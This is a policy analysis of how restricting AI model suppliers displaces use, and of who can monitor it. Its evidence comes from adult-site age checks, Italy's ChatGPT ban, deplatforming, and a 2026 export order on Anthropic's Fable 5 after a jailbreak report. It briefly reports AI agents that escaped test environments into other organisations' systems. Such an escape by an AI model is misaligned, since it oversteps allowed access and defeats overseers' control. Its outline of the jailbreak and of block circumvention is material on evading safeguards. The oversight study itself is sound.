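# Restricting who may supply AI models: effects on influence and oversight

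## Who supplies, adapts and runs AI models, and where controls apply

Governments, companies and developers restrict who may supply, adapt, host or use artificial intelligence (AI) models, the trained systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Some restrictions are law. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market and can fine it for not complying, and the United States requires licences for many exports of the chips that run models. Other restrictions are private, such as when a developer turns away certain customers or an employer allows its staff to use only approved tools. The aims range from keeping hacking tools away from criminals to protecting a company's data.

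The main doubt about such restrictions is how users will respond. Some stop using the restricted model, while others move to another provider or channel (displacement). Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that limiting access without supervised alternatives moves activity from places where someone can at least partly audit it to places where almost nobody can. If he is right, a restriction could reduce the use of one model and still leave the public less safe. Whether it does depends a good deal on who can observe use, and who can stop it, at each stage from training the model to showing the user an answer.

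### From developer to user

A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets through training. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer runs or licenses. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. As Gomes points out, open weights do not make a model open-source software in the full sense. They matter for control because they let people run and change the model without depending on a central provider.

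The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. Suppose an insurer wants to use R1 to draft replies to claims. A software firm downloads the model and trains it further on insurance letters, which makes the firm a fine-tuner. A host, meaning a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them, runs the altered version. The insurer connects that version to its claims system, which makes the insurer the deployer. The claims handler who types a question is the user.

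DeepSeek knows the most about how it trained and tested R1, but it knows nothing about the claims handler. It can stop publishing the weights, but it cannot recall the software firm's copy. The software firm knows what it changed and could have removed DeepSeek's safeguards, but it also cannot see how the model is used after it hands over the file. The host receives every request and returns every answer, so it can record them, refuse some kinds and close the account. However, a request for a claimant's home address looks much the same to the host whether it comes from the fraud department or from a stalker. The insurer has the context that the host lacks, since it knows which employees have access and which databases the model may consult, and it can switch the tool off for one person.

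Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar split of knowledge among the three groups that share duties under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI: model providers, the system providers who build applications, and deployers. Model providers generally have more expertise and money, while the other two know the setting better. A model provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only after someone gives the model particular tools and a particular environment to work in. This matters most for agents, programs that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Some hazards are still easier for the developer to treat. For example, a developer can keep a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than each downstream firm can. The Act's three-way division has no separate category for fine-tuners or hosts.

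If the insurer had chosen a closed model, the developer would probably also have hosted it, and might have fine-tuned it on its own servers. The developer would then have held the requests, the fine-tuned model and the customer account, and could have shut them all off within hours.

### Vetting and monitoring

A vetted provider is a supplier that an authority or a buyer has examined and approved before use begins. Providers can vet their customers in the same way. Monitoring means that someone other than the user can observe use while it is happening and stop it, for example through logs, misuse filters or account bans. A provider can be vetted without the use of its models being monitored, and the reverse is also possible.

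*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes closed-source software that is sold to run on the customer's own devices or servers, possibly in a form the customer cannot inspect or alter. The supplier can choose its customers but has little opportunity to see or limit what they do afterwards. A ministry and its supplier could approve each other, and still nobody outside the ministry would see any of its requests.

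Monitoring without vetting is probably just as common. A service that no authority or buyer has approved may log everything and ban accounts daily. Lohn expects that users turned away by one provider may go to less scrupulous ones, including hosts in an adversary nation and hosts with more permissive policies. Such a host may well monitor use by keeping complete logs, but it may share nothing with the user's own government and may tolerate what another company would stop. Lohn sees some room for agreement, since even adversary nations might both want to keep terrorists off their services.

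Being able to observe how models are used also doesn't mean that a provider does so. Lohn warns that large numbers of users and requests may make it infeasible to screen customers or examine what they ask. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She was referring to OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. A regulator's remark to four journalists is weak evidence, and it concerned tests rather than customers' use. But a developer's own test environment should be the easiest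 place to monitor, so the remark is a reason not to treat a large provider's logs as proof that someone is monitoring.

### Three ways to run one open-weight model

The claims handler could reach R1 by three routes, with identical weights in each.

When someone uses DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek receives the request, can log it and can close the account. To the user, this looks just like a closed model. Unlike with a closed model, however, the same weights are still available elsewhere after a ban, so the user loses some convenience but little capability.

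When a third party hosts a DeepSeek model, the host holds the logs and can cut off users. DeepSeek sees no usage data unless the host shares it. The model keeps any refusal behavior that DeepSeek trained into its weights, but not the filters that DeepSeek runs around its own service. The host has to build its own filters or go without, and a customer who dislikes them can look for another host.

The third route is the user's own machine. Gomes names Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run compressed versions of open-weight models on consumer hardware, outside the cloud and any monitoring there. Any logs are stored on the user's disk and can be deleted by the user, and no provider can cut off access. Consumer hardware generally limits people to smaller or compressed models, but that limit is loosening. Gomes cites the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which came with official instructions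 and compressed variants for local use.

If the insurer runs R1 on its own servers, it can log its employees' requests and revoke their access, so the claims handler's use is monitored but the insurer's own conduct is not. A customer can also rent bare servers and install R1 on them. The server provider can then see the customer's account, payment and load on the machines, but ordinarily not the text of any request. It can cut off service, but it has little basis for deciding when to do so.

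### Where controls apply

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's strongest power, according to its published text of *Article 93*, is to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level, but the clause on withdrawal does not itself set this condition. Before requesting a measure, the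 AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The Commission can intervene, but developers do not need a licence from it before releasing a model. They assess their own models, in most cases under a voluntary code of practice, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission's power also applies only to providers. A withdrawal could end a developer's sales and downloads in the Union, but copies already on private machines would keep running. The heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Gomes observes that the models people can run locally may fall below such thresholds. The Commission therefore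 has the most control over large closed models, whose developers can already monitor users.

So far the European Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, some about how developers monitor models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this statement new in connection with actual incidents. In early December a spokesperson confirmed only requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, while unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission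 calls technical dialogue with providers its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

A market restriction can also cover a kind of product. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale and use of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Regulators have good reason to put pressure on app stores and search engines, since most people find such apps through them, but someone who already runs an open-weight image model at home does not need them to make these images.

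American export controls mostly apply one step further down, to computing power. In November, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to access advanced chips that US controls keep out of their own. The rule also removed a control on exporting model weights that remained from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Export law has also applied to models themselves, through a June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the vetting of data-centre customers by ownership, which does not show what those customers run.

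The table sets out the controls by the point at which they apply. Several examples concern chips, where the rules are most explicit.

| Control | Where it applies | Who imposes it | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market restriction or licence | Release of a model or product | European Commission; national authorities for most AI systems | Since 2 August 2026 the Commission may request a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (European Commission) |
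| Export licence | Shipment abroad | US Commerce Department | Licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions (Holland & Knight) |
| Sanctions list | Dealings with a listed country or company | US government | Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China; the November rule uses it to identify restricted companies (National Law Review) |
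| Customer approval | Before a sale | Developers and governments | An exception for chip deals in the United Arab Emirates that involve only preapproved entities (Holland & Knight) |
| Duties on fine-tuners | After a change to a model | European Union | A significant modification of a general-purpose model brings provider duties; a minor one does not (Gomes) |
| Checks by cloud providers | Rental of computing power | US Commerce Department, through exporters and data centres | Ownership checks on customers, with a licence needed for chips going to data centres that give restricted companies more than 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review) |
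| Approved-supplier list | Purchase or manufacture | Governments and companies | Chip factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status (Holland & Knight) |

Nearly all of these controls determine who may take part, and very few let anyone observe how models are used. Whether anyone can observe use still depends on which of the three routes the user takes.

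### Two outcomes to track

Any restriction has two outcomes, which are each actor's share of use and the share of all use that is monitored. A provider that gains share gains influence, because its filters, prices and terms then apply to more of what people do with AI. Use is monitored if someone other than the user can observe and stop it. The monitored share is the sum, over all routes, of each route's share of total use multiplied by the fraction of that route's use that is monitored.

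A provider's share of requests and the share of requests that are monitored can change separately, as some invented figures show. Out of 100 requests, 60 go to provider A and 30 to provider B, both of which keep logs and ban accounts, and 10 run on people's own machines. An authority then closes A. If all 60 of A's requests move to B, B's share triples to 90% and the monitored share stays at 90%. If instead 30 move to B, 20 move to people's own machines and 10 are no longer made, total use falls to 90 requests and the monitored share to 67%, while unmonitored requests rise from 10 to 30.

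Real figures are harder to find, because logs record only the use that passes through whoever keeps them. Researchers have to estimate the rest from indirect signs such as downloads. Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, as Gomes notes, but a single download may serve a million requests or none. The monitored share of all use can also mislead, because it could hold steady while collapsing among the few users the restriction was meant to stop. Gomes concedes that those who set out to evade oversight will still leave, even where people have supervised alternatives.

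## Where use goes when a provider is restricted

Gomes argues that a severe restriction will probably backfire if people have no supervised alternative. In that case, he expects unapproved tools to spread through informal channels, countries with little computing power to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to providers outside Western regulation. Only some of these changes would reduce oversight, since a foreign cloud company may still monitor use.

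According to Gomes, how much use goes out of sight depends on which of three regimes is in force. Suppose a government bars its universities from a popular chatbot. If it does nothing else, the regime is restriction without a supervised alternative, and Gomes predicts that researchers will drift to offshore providers and hidden infrastructure. If it also sets up a monitored cloud service offering other models and subsidises the universities' access, the regime is restriction with a supervised alternative, and a larger share of the researchers should stay where someone can audit what they do. Gomes prefers the third regime, openness with hardware controls, in which anyone may download a model's weights and safeguards in the chips check how people run them.

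His evidence is mostly about supply. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up, and DeepSeek's production of R1 under severe export restrictions on hardware. These cases show that restrictions don't fully stop the activity they target, but not what share of it continues. To support a thesis about displacement, he would need that figure and some estimate of how much harm the same use does in its new place.

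### A formula for the change in harm

Let s be the amount of use that a provider had before an authority restricted it. Afterwards a fraction a of this use goes to other monitored providers, a fraction b goes to unmonitored ones, a fraction c continues at the restricted provider through circumvention, and a fraction d stops. The four fractions add up to 1. The change in expected harm is

s(a·hM + b·hU + c·hC − hR)

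Here hR is the harm per unit of use at the restricted provider before the restriction, and hM, hU and hC are the harm per unit at monitored providers, at unmonitored providers and under circumvention. The fraction of use that stops, d, does not appear because stopped use does no harm, but a larger d leaves less use in the other three categories. If the result is positive, the restriction increased harm.

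In a hypothetical market, providers A, B and C have 50, 20 and 30 units of use, and A and B are monitored. An authority bans C. Of C's 30 units, 15 move to A and B, 10 move to an unmonitored offshore host and 5 stop. If each monitored unit causes 1 unit of harm and each unmonitored unit causes 3, the use that moved causes 45 units of harm after the ban, 15 at A and B and 30 offshore.

Whether 45 units of harm is an improvement depends on whether C monitored use. If it did, its 30 units of use caused 30 units of harm before the ban, so the ban raised harm by half. If it didn't, they caused 90, so the ban cut harm by half. Users behaved the same way in both cases. This helps an authority, which can usually find out in advance whether a provider monitors use but can only guess where its users will go.

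The factor of 3 is invented, and a smaller one could change the result. If C was monitored, the ban reduces harm only when unmonitored use is less than 1.5 times as harmful as monitored use. With a factor of 3, the ban breaks even only if two units of use stop for every unit that goes offshore. In the example, only half a unit stops.

The harm from circumvention is harder to estimate. Someone who reaches a monitored closed model through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, still appears in the provider's logs, and the provider can still close the account. The harm per unit may be close to its previous level, although a false location makes the user harder to trace. The formula also leaves out the value of the use that stops. If most of C's users were doing ordinary work, an authority would have to weigh that loss separately.

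### Why averages mislead

A few users probably account for most of the harm, but the calculations so far have treated every unit of use at a given provider as equally harmful. In the case where C was monitored, its 30 units of use did 30 units of harm. Suppose 3 of those units did 24 units of harm and the other 27 did 6 in total. As before, 15 units move to A and B, 10 go offshore and 5 stop, and any unit that goes offshore does three times the harm it did at C. The harm after the ban is 80 if the 3 worst units are among those that go offshore and 10 if they are among those that stop, compared with 45 when harm was spread evenly. Counting users would not reveal this difference, because the same number move to each place in every case.

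The worst users are probably the most likely to go offshore. A student who wants help with an essay will be content with a permitted provider. Someone who wants malware will find that permitted providers refuse the request or close the account, so that person has more reason to use an offshore host and will try harder to find one. But some misuse is opportunistic. A teenager who would make a fake nude of a classmate with one click may not bother if setting up the software takes an afternoon. Restrictions therefore probably work better against casual misuse than against planned misuse, and a single average for both would hide the difference.

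### Adult websites

The most complete measurement of the four fractions comes from age checks on pornography sites. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18, for example with a government ID. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, responded by blocking everyone in most of those states. Its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, stayed open without complying.

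*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from about 555,000 computers and phones whose owners had let the measurement company Comscore track them. The paper compares devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it had not, or not yet, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to 8 weeks after. Comscore knows where each device's owner lives, so a visit through a VPN still counts towards the right state.

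Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites, about 50 were at sites that ignored the law and never restricted access, 30 continued at the restricted sites through VPNs, 10 moved from restricted sites to noncompliant ones, and 10 stopped. The first 50 hours were not displaced, because those users never had to move. Only the other 50 hours are s in the formula. Of these, 59% continued by circumvention, 21% went to noncompliant sites and 21% stopped (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

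| Sites among the top 25 | Minutes per device per week before | Estimated minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that restricted access | 2.39 | 1.41 |
| Sites that never did | 2.29 | 2.78 |
| Total | 4.68 | 4.19 |

The noncompliant sites' share of viewing thus rose from 49% to 66%. The laws took business from the companies that obeyed and gave some of it to those that didn't. Brown and colleagues make no claim about harm, but in their figures as much use stopped as moved. Total harm therefore fell if an hour at a noncompliant site is less than twice as harmful as an hour at a compliant one, assuming that an hour at Pornhub through a VPN is as harmful as an ordinary hour there.

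Almost none of the displaced viewing went to sites outside the top 25. This is some evidence that restricting a provider does not drive users to obscure sites, although these users had little reason to go there while two of the three biggest sites were still open.

Brown and colleagues did not observe VPN use directly. They inferred the 30 hours from the time people still spent at sites that should have been closed to them. That time includes a few people who only saw the block notice or who verified their age at a smaller compliant site. The panel contains no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and no private browsing. Desktop computers make up 87% of its devices, but about 92% of Pornhub's US visits come from mobile devices, according to the site's own statistics. The indirect evidence on teenagers is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44,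 apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without.

Search data point the same way. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that had passed age-verification laws with an estimate of what they would have been without the laws, based on states that had none. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main compliant site had fallen by 51%, while searches for the main noncompliant site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPN services by 23.6%.

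The 51% and the 48.1% can't be subtracted to get the net change, because each is a percentage of a different base. In the Comscore data, which measure minutes, time on Pornhub fell by 54%, time on XVideos rose by about a third, and total time on adult sites fell by 8%. A search for a VPN also doesn't mean that anyone used one. Google locates people by their internet address, so it counts someone already using a VPN as being in another state or country. The search data are good evidence of the direction in which people moved, but weak evidence of how many did.

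Online gambling would be a useful comparison, but Brown and colleagues mention it only as another area where governments are considering age checks, and their percentages may not hold there. A gambling site has to take deposits and pay out winnings, so it depends on banks and card companies much more than a free video site does, and an authority can also act through them.

### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. Economists have since used public records from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, to study how programmers worked without ChatGPT, but their results conflict.

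*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Output here means the chance that a user published a new software release on a given day, which was only 2.4% on average, and it halved only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Their total activity on GitHub did not change measurably, and the effect had gone by the third business day.

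The same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, then replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output did not change. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). One explanation the paper offers is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not easily recognise.

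Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the reverse. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and estimated that the ban reduced productivity by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among novices. Their longer period is probably the better guide to what happens after people's first reaction, since four working days before Easter cover very little of a software project. But the three papers also define output differently, and because the effect changes sign with the definition and the period studied, it is not a sound basis for policy.

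All of these numbers describe code. Measuring displacement also requires knowing where the questions to ChatGPT went, and there is less evidence on that. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day after the ban, and by 21 points on average over that week. Tor is a network that hides a user's address, and the number of Italians who entered it through unlisted connections, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%. So people looked for ways around the block at once, and some found them. We can't calculate the fraction c from these figures, because nobody knows how many of the searchers had been using ChatGPT or how many got back in.

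Bonabi and colleagues also looked for substitution. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stayed available during the ban and supported some programming languages better than others. If Italian programmers had switched to it in large numbers, the ban should have done less damage in the languages it supported better. The damage was similar in both groups of languages, so they found no evidence of much switching. They also argue that VPNs made little difference, because their results hold for the first week alone, when few people would have had time to install one. This argument is less convincing, since searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day.

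Italian programmers may also have had few chatbots to switch to. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues cite a May 2024 news report on Claude's European launch, which suggests that Claude was not yet available there at the time. If most rivals were missing, the Italian case is useful evidence about circumvention but not about substitution. Substitution is much easier now that users can choose among dozens of chatbots and download many models.

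### Countries where OpenAI blocks ChatGPT

OpenAI restricts access to ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia, but the restrictions do not seem to have stopped scientists there from using it. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a classifier to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, based on words that early versions overused, such as "delve". They estimated that by August 2023 authors had used ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints, and that use was 7.7% higher in restricted countries than elsewhere.

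Scientists in China and Russia may use ChatGPT more because they want more help with their English, so their higher use doesn't show that the block increased it. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found more use in those with restrictions. This still doesn't show how much scientists would have used ChatGPT without the block, but it makes it unlikely that the block kept many of them out.

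The classifier analyzes only the finished text, so it cannot show whether an author used a VPN, borrowed an account or asked a co-author abroad to run the request. In each case the request still went to OpenAI. The company lost control over which countries used its model, but it probably kept its logs and its ability to refuse requests. This counts as monitored use under the definitions used here, and the loss of oversight that worries Gomes would have been small.

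### Communities removed from large platforms

Social media companies have banned whole communities for hate or harassment, and researchers have often been able to follow the same people to their next site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) covers r/The_Donald and r/Incels, two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit banned them. In both cases the number of posts, active users and newcomers fell significantly. But former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. Working out whether total harm rose or fell therefore requires multiplying the amount of activity by its average harm.

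Other accounts of the same events are much gloomier. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) lists the r/incels ban among the failures because two independent forums appeared and grew rapidly. Both descriptions can be true, since a forum that starts from nothing can grow quickly and still be smaller than the community it replaced. The review also reports that roughly half of the followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory on Voat, a fringe alternative to Reddit, moved to another fringe site when Voat closed. That is one of the few direct estimates of the fraction b, although the other half may have gone somewhere the researchers did not look.

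The evidence is mixed on which users become more toxic after their community is banned. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) reports that toxicity was generally much higher in the new Voat communities than in the corresponding banned ones on Reddit. In a conspiracy community, it rose more among users who left Reddit altogether, but in r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit banned for harassment, it rose more among those who also stayed active on Reddit. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) describes earlier work on how users active on both platforms can carry more extreme views back to the mainstream one. Some of the most committed members therefore stay visible on the mainstream platform, and they can still do harm there.

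Bans on individuals look more successful. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) states its main result in its title. *The Great Ban* (2024), on Reddit's mass removal of communities in 2020, reviews an earlier study of influencers whom Twitter had banned. On average, their supporters became less active and less toxic, but a fraction became much more so.

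The closest parallel to restricting a host is Parler, a social network that went offline when Amazon stopped hosting it. Studies cited in the paper on influencers found that the shutdown did not reduce Parler users' overall consumption of fringe platforms. An influencer who loses an account loses an audience that is hard to rebuild, while Parler's users only had to open a different app.

### Image models that reappeared elsewhere

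Civitai is a large site for sharing image models. Most of what people share there are LoRAs, small files that adapt a general image model to one style, character or person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 Civitai items and flagged 33,804 of them, about 15%, as tailored to the likeness of real people. In May 2025 Civitai banned such models. It cited pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

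Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models. Users had already organised on Discord, a chat service, to save them, and by July a reporter had found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). The uploaders gave the files names such as "Test model", so people could not find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. They had to know about a separate website that matched the old Civitai listings to the new copies.

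The new host's rules did not clearly block the copies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) treats the copies as violations of Hugging Face's policy against sexual content without explicit consent, and adds that some violating models remained accessible after removals. 404 Media points out that the policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and that such models produce sexual images only when a user requests them.

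*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight sites and identified 23,947 image models whose makers advertised them for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. This broad category includes sexual content of all kinds and models of copyrighted characters. On 24 April 2025, one day after Civitai tightened its content rules, a large number of Civitai models appeared on CivArchive, an index that publishes no content policy and links to copies on other sites. The number of new models in this category on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

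Wang and colleagues call this a migration, but it would be more accurate to say that users backed up models when they saw a purge coming, because an archive entry is a copy and the original may still be on Civitai. The paper also reports that 11.99% of the models stayed accessible after their original site had banned them. It gives this share once for all the models and once for those on CivArchive, so it could mean about 2,900 models or about 1,000.

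*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) gives a much higher figure in its study of tools shared on the anonymous forum 4chan for making fake nudes. Nearly all of the models came through one public archive, and the original site had deleted 63% of the models on that archive at least once. The sample includes only models that people were still sharing, so it leaves out every model that vanished for good and cannot show what share of deleted models survive. Only 404 Media's figures start from the deleted models, and they suggest that roughly one in ten had reappeared on Hugging Face within about two months. A plausible reading of these figures together is that deletion hides most models from casual visitors, while the models in demand remain available to people who know where to ask.

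The paper on 4chan concludes that sites should concentrate on preventing harmful models from being published. That is sensible, since no site can delete a file from a user's disk. But later removal may still do some good. Wang and colleagues traced the copies on Hugging Face that CivArchive links to and found that all 3,820 files came from only 424 accounts, so a second host that chose to act could start with a short list of accounts.

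### What carries over to AI

Image models are the nearest match to open-weight language models, because both are files that people can copy and run without the developer. If a site deletes an open-weight model that enough people want, copies will probably appear elsewhere within days. The comparison fails for closed models, because customers who lose access have no downloaded files to keep, unlike Civitai's users. It is also weaker for the largest open-weight language models. A home computer can run a LoRA, which is small, together with its base model, but most people would have to rent hardware to run the largest language models, so they would still depend on a provider.

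The adult-site figures apply best to blocks by location. Pornhub identified people by their internet address, its videos were free, and a VPN was enough to get past the block. If a closed model's developer checks identity documents or requires a payment card from a permitted country, much less than 59% of the restricted use should continue through circumvention. The finding about noncompliant rivals transfers more easily, because when two of the three largest suppliers ignore a rule, much of the activity is outside it from the start, however users respond.

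AI models are also often poorer substitutes for one another than adult sites are. A user who moves from the best closed model to an open-weight one may lose some capability. How much depends on the open-weight lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. For dangerous work, this loss of capability could matter more than monitoring. If the offshore model cannot complete the task, hU may be lower than hM even though nobody monitors its use. For everyday misuse, such as writing fraudulent emails, a weaker model is probably good enough, so the user loses little by moving.

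Of the findings on platform bans, the drop in activity should apply least to AI models. People join a community for its other members, so each member who doesn't move to the new site makes it less attractive to the rest. A model answers questions just as well if nobody else uses it. However, the people who alter and share models depend on one another, as the archivists on Discord did, so a ban might slow the supply of new harmful versions even where it does little to stop the use of old ones.

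The measurements cover hours, searches, posts, files and lines of code, and most end within weeks or months. None weights users by the damage they could do. That gap is tolerable for pornography laws, where the concern is how many minors watch and for how long. It is serious for restrictions on models that can help with cyberattacks, because one capable user who moves to an unmonitored host could do more damage than thousands who stop would have done.

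## Withdrawing a leading closed model: the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two closed models because they might aid cyberattacks. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block that ability. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of approved organisations for cyber defence, as it had done with an earlier Mythos model.

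### The letter, the shutdown and the return

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. According to the letter as quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

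The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

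The government has said less. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments were the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

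Anthropic replied on 12 June that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities in tests, and that every model it tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules. It argued that no leading developer could release anything new if the government recalled every model open to a jailbreak like this one.

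Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted to get its product back on sale. Even if the results are accurate, they don't fully answer the worry. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so a request that gets past the filters with a harmless result could be a warning that another will get further. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether a narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall. CAISI seems to have been closer to Anthropic's view of the safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

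On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that these partners were more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

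Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, which inconveniences programmers who had nothing to do with the episode.

### How a rule about foreigners closed the models to everyone

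Anthropic said it shut out Americans as well because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The email address, payment card and internet address that ordinarily come with an account do not show citizenship. Checking passports would not have been enough either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations do not count lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons. Anthropic would therefore have had to check the immigration status of every foreign citizen in the country.

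Many users also have no account with Anthropic. Suppose a software firm in Ohio builds Fable 5 into a code review tool, and a contractor in Toronto uses it. The request comes from the firm's server, so Anthropic sees an American customer. Only the firm knows who its contractors are, and it may not know their nationality. National Law Review points out that compliance has to cover this kind of access too, along with internal tools and agents that call a model automatically.

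Anthropic would breach an export order if it wrongly admitted a foreigner, but would only lose some revenue and annoy a customer if it wrongly refused an American. A supplier that cannot tell the two apart therefore has good reason to refuse both. The same should happen under any rule that depends on user information the supplier does not have.

A narrower order could have avoided a total shutdown. One of the two provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Anthropic could probably have blocked connections from those countries within hours, although some users would have evaded the block with a VPN. Commerce's order instead covered foreigners everywhere, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which left nothing to reach through a VPN.

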